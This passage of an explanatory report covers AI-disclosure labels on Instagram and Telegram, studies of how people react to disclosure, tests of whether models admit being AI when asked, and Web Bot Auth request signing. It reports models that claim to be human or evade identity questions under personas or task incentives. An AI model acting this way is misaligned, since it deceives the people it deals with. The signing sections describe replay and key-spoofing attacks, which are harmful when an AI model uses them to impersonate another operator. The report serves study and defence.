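Instagram's label resembles the others but now identifies profiles that feature AI-generated people. It launched in May 2026 as "AI creator", a voluntary label for people who mostly post AI-generated material. On 31 August, Instagram renamed it "AI-generated profile" and began penalising profiles that need the label but don't have it. According to Net Influencer's *Instagram to Limit the Reach of Unlabeled AI-Generated Profiles*, the label applies when the person featured on a profile "was generated or substantially created with AI". If Instagram detects such a profile without the label, it notifies the owner and may stop recommending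 the profile to people who don't already follow it. Owners who add the label themselves don't lose reach.

MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that Instagram's stated reason was that people dislike following someone who seems human and later finding out that the person is AI-generated. The label therefore applies to the person shown in the pictures. An invented model's profile needs it even if a human writes every caption and answers every message, while a real cyclist can hand her whole account, including her private messages, to an agent without needing the label. Neither the label nor its absence reliably shows whether software or a human runs the account.

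A third kind of label, the content label, shows how a particular picture, video or text was made. Meta has announced penalties for missing content labels too. Bell (2026), in *Meta Will Start Penalizing Accounts That Don't Label 'Realistic' AI Content*, reported on 2 December that creators who don't disclose their use of AI will lose reach on Instagram and Facebook. The penalty applies to the account, although the missing label belongs on the post. If a human seller uses AI to invent a photograph of a spotless bicycle, she needs a content label but no account label. The reverse is true when an agent uploads her genuine photograph of the scratched one.

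Account labels and content labels can also interfere with each other. When Instagram launched its account label, a post that already carried the "AI info" content label showed only the content label, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label*. Someone scrolling past would learn that AI had a part in the post, but not that the account mostly posts such material. A platform that uses both labels should be able to show them on the same post.

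### An account that an agent uses for one evening

All these rules work best when an account belongs either to a person or to software. The account that the bicycle buyer lends to her agent fits neither description. In May 2026, Telegram's *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles* announced that every user could lend an account this way, by connecting a bot to their profile and letting it answer messages on their behalf. Previously, only subscribers could do this.

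The owner chooses which chats the bot may read and whether it may reply. According to Telegram's documentation, the bot can reply only in private chats that have received a message in the past 24 hours, so it can't approach strangers. If the bicycle were for sale on Telegram, the woman would write first, the seller would answer, and the agent could then take over. The woman would see a bar at the top of the chat for managing the bot. Telegram's terms forbid developers to conceal the bot's activity from the account's owner, but the same list of duties doesn't include telling the other person in the chat.

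Some vendors advertise the lack of a visible bot label. SendPulse's *Use Telegram Business in chatbots* promises that automated chats will look no different to subscribers and calls this a way to "humanize customer communication while still automating it". Su (2026), in *Telegram Business Account Support*, promotes an assistant that replies under the owner's name and picture with "no bot label". These are sales pages, but they describe the feature much as Telegram does. In the EU, the agent's provider would still have to disclose the use of AI, regardless of what Telegram displays.

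One option is to label the whole account, which is simple and lets the seller see the label before reading the message. But the woman's account would then be labelled "automated" even when she writes to her sister, and after a few such cases people would learn that the label is often wrong. Reddit encourages separate accounts for automation and personal use, which suits a developer with a weather bot. On a marketplace, however, the woman's good ratings would stay with her old account, and a seller has good reason to distrust a new account with no history.

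Labelling the session fits a handover better. A line in the chat could read "An AI agent is now replying for this user", and another could mark the user's return. Some products already track who is replying. Su's assistant stops replying in a conversation for 30 minutes after the owner types a message there, and the same event could change the label. But chats have no clear beginning or end, so a seller who opens her phone the next morning and reads the last three messages may miss the line.

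A label on each message stays correct even if an agent negotiates a price and its user then asks the seller a question herself. It also leaves a record in case the two parties later disagree about who offered what. Telegram already stores the necessary information. According to Telegram's *Connected business bots*, each message that a connected bot sends for a user carries a flag and the bot's identity. Judging by the vendors' descriptions, recipients don't see this information. The objection to labelling every message is that people stop noticing a label they see forty times an hour.

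It is probably best to record automation for each message and display it for each session. The platform would announce a handover once in the chat and put a small mark on the agent's messages, but not on the account holder's own. It would label a whole account only if software runs it all or nearly all of the time. Messages that the agent drafts but the account holder properly reviews and sends would need no mark.

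Platform labels don't help if an agent operates a person's account through a browser, because the platform has no flag to display. Slack and Telegram help by offering official ways for an agent to act in a person's name. Platforms that offer no such route and ban automation of personal accounts outright push agents towards the browser, where nobody can label them reliably.

### How people respond when they know

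Operators have a commercial reason to avoid labels. The best-known evidence is a field experiment by Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues (2019), *Machines vs. Humans*, which randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a human worker or a chatbot. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was doing the same job.

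That is a very large effect, measured with real purchases, but it comes from highly structured calls at one company, years before most people had used a language model. The researchers found a smaller drop in purchases when disclosure came later in the call and among customers who had used chatbots before. In the EU, disclosing late isn't a lawful way to reduce the drop. The finding about experience suggests that the drop may have shrunk as chatbots have become familiar, though it can't show by how much.

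Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon, Soroye and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Some played with a bot and some with a human, and the researchers either told them the truth about which it was or lied. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing a bot. Playing many rounds with a cooperative bot didn't remove people's bias against bots.

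More recent studies find that the effect of a label depends heavily on the purpose of the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people judged the message to be, or whether they would share it. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

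With emotional support, by contrast, people find the same kind of reply more empathic and supportive when they think a human wrote it. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Li, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) found this across nine studies with 6,282 participants, who received AI-written replies to their personal experiences and were told that either a human or an AI had written them. A seller who wants to know when someone will collect a bicycle is closer to the reader of a policy argument than to a person looking for comfort, so a label would put the buyer's agent at some disadvantage, but a much smaller one than the sales bot faced in 2019. This is a guess, because no experiment here tested a private seller dealing with an agent.

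*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments on trust in people and organisations that used AI in their work, such as professors, analysts and investment funds. Those who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those who didn't, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but trust fell further when a third party exposed it. In April 2025, University of Zurich researchers reported a test in which undisclosed AI accounts changed Reddit users' minds more effectively than humans did. Social Media Today describes a similarly negative reaction, with anger from users who had unknowingly taken part. The test had no labelled accounts for comparison, so it can't show what effect a label would have had.

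### Making it worth an operator's while to label

A rough calculation shows what platforms are up against. Let *d* be the share of its business that an account loses by carrying a label, *p* the probability that the platform catches it without one, and *s* the share of business it loses if caught. An operator who cares only about business will label when

*d* < *p* × *s*.

If the label reduces sales by 79.7%, as in the telephone experiment, even complete exclusion (*s* = 1) works only if the platform catches about four in five hidden accounts. If the label reduces sales by 10% and accounts that are caught lose half their business, catching just over one in five is enough. The experiments therefore matter to enforcement as well as to marketing, because a mediocre detector is enough to enforce a label that people barely mind.

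A platform can act on all three quantities. Instagram's promise that labelled profiles keep their reach lowers *d*, and its demotion of unlabelled ones raises *s*. Instagram can't control how viewers react, so *d* doesn't fall to zero. The promise also has to hold in practice. The blogger astral100 describes a clearly labelled question-and-answer bot at a 2026 conference that Bluesky suspended on its first day and later restored, while two covert political accounts stayed up. This is a single unconfirmed report from a writer arguing a position, but developers who heard a few like it would learn that a label attracts moderators. Platforms could offset that by having a human review a labelled account before suspending it, unless it is doing obvious harm.

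Reddit relies more on controlling access. It offered a bounty for early registration, and from January unregistered apps risk losing their connection to Reddit, which most of them depend on for their entire business. This gives developers a reason to register, but it has little effect on a spammer who expects to lose each account within days and has hundreds more. Reddit removes around 100,000 accounts a day, according to Help Net Security, and a labelling policy will not persuade the owners of those accounts to register.

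Stronger penalties also make false accusations more harmful. If Instagram's detector mistakes a real woman's smooth skin for a sign of AI, Instagram could stop recommending her account, and she would have to appeal through Account Status, the tool that shows users whether Instagram has restricted them. A study of pole dancers' experience with that tool, reported by the London School of Economics (LSE), called it "merely performative". The study concerned restrictions on content rather than AI labels, but users challenge both through the same route, so the fairness of demoting an account for a missing label depends on how well that appeal process works.

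### A checklist for a label

A platform can test a label by showing it on an ordinary phone to a handful of people who have never seen it. Most of the points below take a few minutes to check.

- Does the wording identify what is automated? "AI agent replying for this user" is clear. "App" could mean that someone sent the message from an app, and "assistant" could be a person's job.
- Does it avoid claiming too much? "Automated" shouldn't suggest that the platform has checked the operator, the principal or the agent's authority to buy anything.
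- Can the reader see it where she reads the message? It belongs beside the sender's name in the conversation, in the inbox and in the notification on a locked phone. A label on the profile is a useful addition but isn't enough.
- Does it appear before she replies, and does it change when a person takes over?
- Does it survive forwarding? The platform should store the label with the message and copy it when someone forwards or quotes the message, or exports the chat. A screenshot or pasted text can still lose it, so the agent's first message should also contain the disclosure in words.
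- Does it stay on old messages after the owner disconnects the agent or deletes the account?
- Can a screen reader, the software that reads a screen aloud to blind people, find it? The label must be real text or an icon with a text description, and the software should read it together with the sender's name. A coloured ring around a profile picture fails this test.
- Does the screen reader announce a handover when it happens? Web pages can mark such a line as a status message, so that the software reads it out without moving the user away from what she is typing.
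- Is it legible? The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual international standard, ask for a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background, and pale grey lettering under a username often falls short.

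## Making an agent say that it is an AI

People can see an AI label only on a screen, and only if the platform displays it. If a courier company answers an agent's email by asking for a phone call, its dispatcher hears only a voice. A shop that embeds another company's agent in its website may leave out the label that the company displays in its own app. If a seller copies an agent's offer into a message to a friend, the label isn't copied with it. In all these cases, people learn that they are dealing with an AI only if the agent tells them.

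People probably won't notice by themselves that they are talking to an AI. Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time and then choose which was human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, people chose it as the human 73% of the time.

### At the start, at intervals or when asked

An opening disclosure is easy to add and informs people who would never think to ask, and EU law already requires one. But a dispatcher who takes over a call from a colleague will miss it, as will anyone who receives only the end of a forwarded conversation.

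Periodic reminders reach some of these people, but they interrupt the conversation. They make sense in a long call or when someone new joins, but add little to a short exchange, such as a bicycle sale that takes six messages.

If an agent says that it is an AI only when asked, the disclosure doesn't interrupt anyone, and it works on any channel that can carry the question. But it depends on somebody asking, and it is harder to guarantee than a fixed opening notice.

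### What counts as a question and an answer

In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) propose that an AI should explicitly say it is an AI whenever someone directly asks. They want developers to build this behavior into the model itself, so that it still works when another company uses the model on its own website or phone line.

The proposal separates questions about identity from questions about role. "Are you human?" is an identity question, because a system can't be both an AI and a human. But an AI can act as a maths tutor or a girlfriend, so questions about those are role questions, and it can answer them in character. The table applies the proposal's categories to questions the bicycle seller might ask.

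| The seller's question | What it asks about | Must the agent disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you a bot?" | Identity | Yes |
| "Joking aside, you're an AI, right?" | Identity, as a check on reality | Yes, stepping out of any role |
| "Admit you're a person. Are you an AI?" | Identity, with pressure to deny it | Yes |
| "Are you the buyer's assistant?" | Role | No |
| "How long have you been cycling?" | A human past, but not identity directly | No, though it may clarify |
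| "What's your favourite colour?" | Neither | No |

When someone asks an agent whether it is an AI, only a clear acknowledgement counts as an answer. "I'm here to help with your listing!" fails, and so does "No, I'm Anna." An agent called Anna can keep its name and chatty manner as long as it says it is an AI when asked, and it can go back to the role afterwards.

The rule about cycling works for a companion app, whose user normally knows that the character is invented. It is too weak for an agent that contacts strangers, because the agent could reply "since I was six" and deceive the seller without breaking the rule. Such an agent should be allowed to avoid the question but not to make up a personal history.

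### What developers ask of their own models

Anthropic's published policy for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), deals with this case better. It distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own views. A user who asks for a story about a cyclist knows that the cyclist is made up, but the seller doesn't, so the same sentence would deceive her. Operators may give Claude another name and personality and have it not reveal which company built it, but they may not have it claim to be human when someone directly and sincerely asks.

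*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a related clause under which Claude should "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know". This clause doesn't strictly cover the seller, because she is not the agent's user, but the constitution's general rule against deceiving anyone Claude interacts with does cover her.

A model developer's rule binds the companies that build on its model only if the rule outranks their instructions. OpenAI (2025) sets out this ranking in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the top-level rules, but companies building on its models can switch off many of the lower-level defaults. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Spec on 87% of test prompts. The prompts tested everything from honesty to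 writing style in simple text conversations. They did not test agents at work, and there is no separate figure for disclosing AI identity, so the result is little help in choosing a model for a bicycle-buying agent.

### How often models disclose

Gausen and colleagues tested their proposal with 20 wordings of the identity question and 35 system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation. They ran every combination ten times on each of six models, for 7,000 text cases per model. For the two models that also accept speech, six synthetic voices read the questions aloud, adding 42,000 speech cases per model.

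Most models disclosed that they were AIs almost every time when the system prompt asked only for a helpful assistant. When the prompt gave them a simple persona, such as a name, a sex and an age, most of the text models disclosed it less than half the time, even though the prompt didn't ask them to hide anything. Operators could prevent almost all disclosure by telling a model to conceal that it was an AI, and later tests of newer models found the same.

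The result for simple personas is more worrying for honest operators, because a shop that names its support agent Sophie to sound friendly may unintentionally make it deny being an AI. Results from text also don't reliably apply to phone calls. GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in speech than in text, while the other speech model, Hume's EVI, showed no consistent pattern.

The experiment tested only single questions and replies, all in English and in wording that the researchers chose, and developers have since released newer models. A follow-up from the same group, *RealityTest* (2026), addressed several of these limits. The researchers asked 784 people in 49 countries what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI, and collected 3,152 written and spoken responses in five languages. They then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models,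 each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent.

Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% in text and from 10% to 57% in speech. In text, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate at 92%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 86% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 66%. Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed about 30% of the time and Mistral Large 8%. Over the full evaluation, 35% of replies claimed to be human and another 20% were evasive. The roles again explain part of the problem, because Opus 4.6 disclosed close to 90% of the time without a role (in English only). The gap between the two Claude models shows that a developer's policy doesn't determine how a particular model will behave.

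The wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in text, and the choice of model for 18%. Even Haiku 4.5 disclosed only 40% of the time in response to its worst wordings. Models disclosed an estimated 22% to 29% of the time when they played someone making unsolicited contact, and 51% to 59% when they directed people to the right service. Unsolicited contact is the closest of the settings to an agent messaging a private seller. Twenty turns of earlier conversation raised disclosure in some scenarios and lowered it in others, even for the same model.

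These models were answering questions rather than carrying out tasks. Wynne, in *Is This a Bot?*, tested eight flagship models on agent tasks, and seven claimed to be human without being told to when the task rewarded it. This count doesn't show how often each model lied. But a bicycle buyer's agent will have the same incentive whenever a seller writes "no bots, please", and this is the closest evidence so far to its situation.

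### Training, filters and a safe phrase

Developers can train models to disclose that they are AIs by rewarding truthful answers to identity questions, even when the operator's instructions push the other way. The aim is a model whose name and manner can be changed but which always discloses that it is an AI when asked. Trained behavior carries over to every product that uses the model, but a model can also learn a superficial habit, such as starting replies with "As an AI" when nobody asked. Adding a line to the system prompt can't replace training. When Gausen and colleagues added a standing instruction to disclose to prompts that otherwise demanded concealment, the disclosure rate stayed below 25%.

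An output filter is a separate program that watches for identity questions and either triggers a disclosure or blocks an evasive reply. The operator can update it without retraining the model, so it is the most practical fix for an honest company whose agent doesn't disclose that it is an AI. But the filter has to recognise the question first, and people word it in many different ways. A dishonest company will remove a filter that it controls, so Gausen and colleagues want filters coupled directly to the model.

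They also consider a fixed safe phrase, such as "AI alert", that would make any AI disclose what it is, whatever role it was playing. The phrase would be easy to remember and very easy to test, but they reject it because it protects only people who know it, would be hard to standardise across languages, and may fail if someone gets it slightly wrong. Attackers would also know exactly which input to disable. Once people trusted the phrase, they would take a scammer's agent that ignored it to be human. Ordinary questions carry the same risk, but a phrase advertised as guaranteed would make it worse.

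None of these remedies helps a person who suspects nothing. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge this, citing criminals who clone a relative's voice to demand a ransom. They argue that disclosure when asked still has some defensive value, because a criminal must either risk exposure when asked or work to suppress the answer. Their own results suggest that suppressing it takes little effort, so this is a weak deterrent.

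Even people who suspect that they are talking to an AI may not ask. Only 31% of the responses in *RealityTest* asked about identity directly, and 37% didn't probe it at all, although participants were told to find out (some had misunderstood the task). People asked directly less often in dating scenarios, probably because they feared offending a real match, and a seller who wants her €240 may be just as reluctant to insult a buyer. Indirect questions are also less likely to get the truth. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked models to explain their expertise. They revealed that they were AIs in at least 99.8% of replies when they had no professional role, and in 36.2% when they had one, such as neurosurgeon or financial adviser. Disclosure when asked is therefore best treated as a backup for the opening notice.

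### An acceptance test

An operator can check the opening notice once for each channel by sending a chat message and an email, making a phone call, and confirming that the notice arrives each time. Testing how the agent answers when asked whether it is an AI takes many trials, because a model that usually answers truthfully may sometimes evade the question.

Suppose the agent fails to disclose with probability *p* each time someone asks. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

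*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

An operator who sees no failures in 300 trials can say, with 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 1% for questions like those tested. A limit of 5% requires 59 trials without a failure, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. An operator who wants to allow one failure and still claim 1% should plan for 473 trials from the start.

A test with no failures doesn't show that the agent never fails. If 10,000 people a year ask it whether it is human, a failure rate just under 1% would leave nearly 100 of them without a straight answer.

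The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but a model usually gives the same answer when a question is repeated. In *RealityTest*, all five runs of the same text case agreed between 52% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. If an operator asks 20 questions 15 times each and the repeats always agree, the test amounts to 20 trials, and a clean result supports a limit of only 14%. Using 300 different wordings is much better. The *RealityTest* dataset includes 573 direct questions that people typed, with English translations of those in other languages.

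The rest of the test should match the agent's real work as closely as possible:

- Test the finished agent with its persona, instructions and tools, since the bare model may behave much better.
- Ask at different points, including the first reply, the middle of a negotiation and after a long exchange.
- Include conversations in which honesty is costly, such as a seller who refuses to deal with bots. If these make up only 30 of the 300 trials, a clean result limits the failure rate in such conversations to about 10%, so they deserve 300 trials of their own.
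- Test speech separately, with recordings of real people, and test each language that the agent uses.
- Count evasions as failures, and have a person read every reply. About 2% of the replies that the automated grader in *RealityTest* marked as disclosures were not disclosures according to human readers, and errors on that scale could hide the very failures the test is looking for.
- Repeat the test with new wordings whenever the model or its instructions change, and record every attempt. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials by luck, and an operator who runs the test ten times without fixing anything has about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean result to show.

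## Signing an agent's web requests

A seller can ask whether she is talking to an AI, but a marketplace's computers must be set to handle an agent's requests before anyone can question it. Software sends a website a request whenever it loads a page, submits a message or pays. The request starts with a few lines of text called headers, which describe the sender and what is being requested. A site that allows only some agents has to tell them apart by these headers and the network address the request came from.

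### Names, addresses and shared secrets

Google describes names and network addresses as the de facto standard for verifying bots. A program gives its name in the User-Agent header. Anyone can copy that name, and in DataDome's test most sites let through requests that used a copied one. The header also causes problems for honest agents. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that an agent driving an ordinary browser may need to identify itself as that browser for pages to display properly, even if it is also meant to identify itself to the site as an agent.

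Network addresses are harder to fake, because the site replies to the address the request came from. An operator can publish the address ranges its agents use, and the site can check each visitor against the list. But many agents run on rented cloud computers, whose addresses belong to the cloud company, so the list is weak evidence of who is renting them. An operator can buy its own addresses, but they are expensive, take specialist knowledge to set up and may have a bad reputation from an earlier owner. Nottingham (2025) notes that blocking an address can also hurt other people who use it, at the time or later.

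A shared secret works like a password that the agent sends with every request. This is fine for two companies with a contract, but an agent that might shop anywhere would need either a separate secret for every site or one secret held by thousands of sites. Any site holding that common secret could leak it or use it to pose as the agent.

A signature avoids this last problem because sites hold only the public key. The operator also doesn't need its own network addresses or an agreement with each site.

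### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, a way of signing agents' requests, in May 2025. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is now turning it into a standard. Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google wrote the group's September 2026 draft. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, the group had planned to submit its specifications for approval in April 2026, so the work is late and the details may still change.

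The draft builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard for signing selected parts of a web request. It works like this:

1. The operator makes a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a small file, the key directory, on its own website. The file has a fixed path, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, so other sites know where to look.
2. For each request, the agent's software puts together a short text with the destination's domain name, the operator's web address, the time of signing and an expiry time. It signs this text with the secret key.
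3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a description of what it covers and the operator's web address.
4. The site reads that address and fetches the key directory, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The site finds the key that the request names, checks the signature and confirms that it hasn't expired.
6. The site keeps (caches) the directory for a while, so later requests from the same operator need no fetch.

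The fourth step is risky for the site because a stranger chooses the address its server fetches. A hostile visitor could give the address of a machine inside the site's private network, or of a file so large that it ties up the server. Meunier and Major recommend blocking private addresses and limiting the file's size and the time spent fetching it.

A site that checks the signature may find it valid, find it invalid, or be unable to decide, for example because the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major want sites to keep the third outcome separate from the other two, since an outage doesn't show that the agent is an impostor.

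### One request in detail

Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent asks the marketplace for a listing. The table shows the request. The times and the shortened key and signature come from the draft's example, and the site names are invented.

| Part of the request | Value | What it tells the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| First line | `GET /listings/4417` | The agent wants to read this page |
| `Host` | `bikes.example` | The request is for this site |
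| `Signature` | `sig=abc==` | The signature itself, which is much longer in practice |
| `Signature-Input`, covered parts | `"@authority"`, `"signature-agent"` | The agent signed the site's name and its operator's address |
| `Signature-Input`, `created` | `1700000000` | When the agent signed, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `Signature-Input`, `expires` | `1700011111` | When the signature stops being valid |
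| `Signature-Input`, `keyid` | `ba3e64==` | A fingerprint of the public key to use |
| `Signature-Input`, `tag` | `web-bot-auth` | The purpose of the signature |
| `Signature-Agent` | The secure web address of `agent.example` | Where to find the public key |

The signature stays valid for

1,700,011,111 − 1,700,000,000 = 11,111 seconds,

or 3 hours, 5 minutes and 11 seconds. The agent signed at 22:13:20 UTC on 14 November 2023, so the marketplace should reject the signature after 01:18:31 the next morning. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours.

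The signature doesn't cover the first line of the request, so the check still succeeds if someone changes the listing number. It fails if someone changes `bikes.example` to the courier's site.

### Replay

In a replay, someone records a signed request and sends it again without having the secret key. Web Bot Auth uses timestamps, which only limit how long a copied signature works. A fresh challenge would make a recorded signature useless, but Web Bot Auth normally skips it to save a round trip on every visit.

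Encryption hides the headers from most eavesdroppers, but the marketplace and any network company that handles its traffic see them, and they may end up in log files. A dishonest marketplace couldn't use a copied signature at the courier's site, because the signature covers the destination. But a thief could attach the copied signature to any action on any page of the marketplace.

An attacker who copies a signature could also attach it to any content, because the minimum signature in Web Bot Auth doesn't cover the content of the request. An offer altered from €240 to €420 would pass the check. An operator can prevent this by also signing the type of request, the page and a digest, which is a short fingerprint of the content. Meunier and Major don't require a digest, because most automated requests only fetch pages and an agent would have to hold each message in full before sending it. That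 is reasonable for a search engine's crawler, but a marketplace that accepts offers and payments from agents should require the digest for those requests.

Shorter lifetimes also help, but they leave less room for clock error. If the agent's signatures last 60 seconds and the marketplace's clock is two minutes fast, the marketplace will treat every signature as expired. For a payment, the marketplace can instead refuse the first attempt and ask for a new signature that includes a nonce, a number it will accept only once. This brings back the challenge and its extra round trip. The marketplace's servers must also share a record of used nonces, or two copies of a request could reach different servers at the same moment and both succeed.

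### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at a particular web address signed the covered parts of the request. According to Meunier and Major, it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised.

A scammer can register a respectable-sounding domain name, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The marketplace can verify that the requests come from that domain, but it has to find out some other way who owns it. Even a signature from a company the marketplace knows doesn't show that the agent will behave well, because a malfunctioning agent can also sign its requests correctly. The signature also doesn't reveal whether a thief is using that company's agent through a stolen account. Proving that the buyer delegated the purchase requires a separate credential.

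Some companies promise more than this. Browserbase, which runs browsers in the cloud for other companies' agents, wrote that Web Bot Auth would let it "assert the good intentions of our customer's agents". Browserbase may well vet its customers, but a website can't tell from the signature whether it does.

A signature lets a site tell that today's visitor holds a key from the same address as last month's visitor, so the site can keep a record of how that operator's agents behave and limit or block them if necessary. The protocol doesn't prevent an operator with a bad record from abandoning its address and starting again at a new one, so a site shouldn't put much trust in an address it has never seen before.

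Signatures could also help platforms label agents that use a person's account through a browser. If the agent signs its requests, the platform can connect each signed request to the message it carried and show the recipient "AI agent replying for this user". Signing is easiest for agents that run on the operator's servers. If an agent runs on the user's laptop, either the secret key has to be on the laptop, where somebody could copy it, or the requests have to pass through the operator first.

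People who run their own agents also face a privacy problem. Meunier and Major advise that a key should represent a company or a role, because a key tied to one person lets sites track that person. If the buyer builds her own agent and publishes a key for it, she is the only person using that key's address, so every marketplace she visits could recognise her and share its records of her with the others.

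### Changing keys and looking them up

An operator should replace its keys from time to time, a practice called key rotation. It publishes the new key next to the old one, starts signing with the new one, and then removes the old one. The web address stays the same, so the operator keeps its reputation with every site that has dealt with it.

A stolen key can keep working after the operator removes it from the directory, because sites use their cached copy until it expires. The sample directory in the draft allows copies to last 86,400 seconds, or one day. If a thief steals a key at noon and the operator removes it at 12:10, a marketplace that refreshed its copy at 12:09 could accept the thief's requests until 12:09 the next day. The draft has no revocation mechanism, so the operator can't warn the marketplace sooner. The operator could have limited copies to one hour, but sites might then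 fetch the directory up to 24 times as often.

A site must also look up each key by both its fingerprint and the address that published it. Suppose a swindler publishes a key on his own site and makes one ordinary visit to the marketplace, which saves the key. On his next visit he signs with the same key but gives Google's address as his own. If the marketplace searches its saved keys by fingerprint alone, it finds the swindler's key, confirms the signature and records the visit as Google's. Google can't detect or stop this, even by changing its keys, because the marketplace never fetches Google's directory.

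If the marketplace instead looks for Google's address paired with this key, it finds nothing. It then fetches Google's directory, doesn't find the key there either, and so doesn't attribute the request to Google.

Conversely, someone could copy another operator's public key onto their own site. Jonathan Hoyland raised this at the working group's November 2025 meeting, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). The copier gains little under the current draft, because they lack the secret key and the signature on the real owner's requests covers the owner's address. An operator can also sign the directory with each key in it, which shows that the holders of those keys agreed to appear at that address.

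### What happens to a name without proof

Signing takes work, so an operator will want to know what an agent loses by giving its name without proving it. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured this on 4,705 popular websites in October 2026. Cloaking means showing one visitor a different page from the one others get at the same address.

Chen and colleagues requested up to three pages from each site under 16 identities, including Chrome, other browsers, search engines and AI agents. They sent 18 requests for each page, at least two seconds apart. The first, the last and one at a random point in between used Chrome's name, and the other 15 identities came in random order. All the requests came from one university network and the same software, so in nearly every case only the name differed. The researchers counted a refusal only if the site had accepted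 Chrome on the same page. They used the randomly placed Chrome request as a control to measure how often a site refuses a visitor by chance.

| Name in the request | What the name belongs to | Sites that refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (control) | Ordinary browser | 0.2% |
| Firefox | Ordinary browser | 0.5% |
| Unknown bot | An invented research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User | Anthropic's program for loading pages on a user's behalf | 17.7% |
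| HeadlessChrome | Chrome running without a window, common in automation | 18.6% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI's program for loading pages on a user's behalf | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | Google's search crawler | 21.6% |
| python-requests | A standard tool for writing scripts | 23.1% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic's crawler for training data | 27.8% |

These refusals were deliberate or at least systematic, since 98.6% of the refusals of AI names recurred when the researchers returned four to five days later. Shopping sites were stricter than average, with 29.3% refusing programs that load pages for AI users. Less popular sites refused such programs less often, at rates of 7.8% to 10.9%. Refusals also depended on the network, and from a home connection, 16.0% of a smaller sample of sites refused ChatGPT-User on their homepages.

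When a site blocks an agent, the block affects what the agent tells its user. Chen and colleagues gave six language models the block page that an agent had received in place of the real page, and asked them to summarize it and say what the site offered. Their answers differed materially from answers based on the real page 83 to 100 percentage points more often than answers based on two ordinary visits differed from each other. A buyer whose agent couldn't open a listing might therefore get a wrong description of the bicycle instead of an error message.

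The researchers then tried to open 180 pages with Anthropic's real page-loading program, after their imitation of it had been denied access to all of them. The real program loaded 77% of the pages and skipped another 14% because of the sites' published rules or opt-outs. Sites blocked only 2%. Excluding the skipped pages, the program loaded about 90%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, given how consistently the sites had refused the imitation.

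So most of these sites seem to have refused an unproven claim to be Anthropic's agent but let in the agent itself. However, the real agent used a network address from Anthropic's published range and ran different software from the imitation, so sites could recognise it without a signature. Chen and colleagues conclude that signed requests are the remedy. This is plausible, but they couldn't sign requests as a company, and they list a test of signed requests as future work. Their experiment doesn't show whether a small operator with a valid signature and an ordinary cloud address would be received as well as Anthropic was.

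The researchers also describe the refusals as a penalty for honesty, which is only partly right. An honest small operator has no reason to call its agent ChatGPT-User. Under a new name, the agent would be treated more like the unknown bot, which 5.7% of sites refused, about five percentage points more than if it posed as Firefox. The large penalty falls on impostors and on honest operators who leave their tool's default name in place. More sites will refuse an agent accurately labelled python-requests than one falsely labelled ChatGPT.

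Software still gets the most access by posing as a browser. Of the refusals it met when using an AI name, 61% disappeared when the same software called itself Chrome. For an operator to find honesty worthwhile, a signature would need to restore most of that access, and no one has yet measured whether it does.

The study covered only reading public pages. The researchers avoided login, search and shopping-cart pages, so their figures don't measure how often a marketplace would stop an agent from messaging or paying a seller.

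### Who signs and who checks

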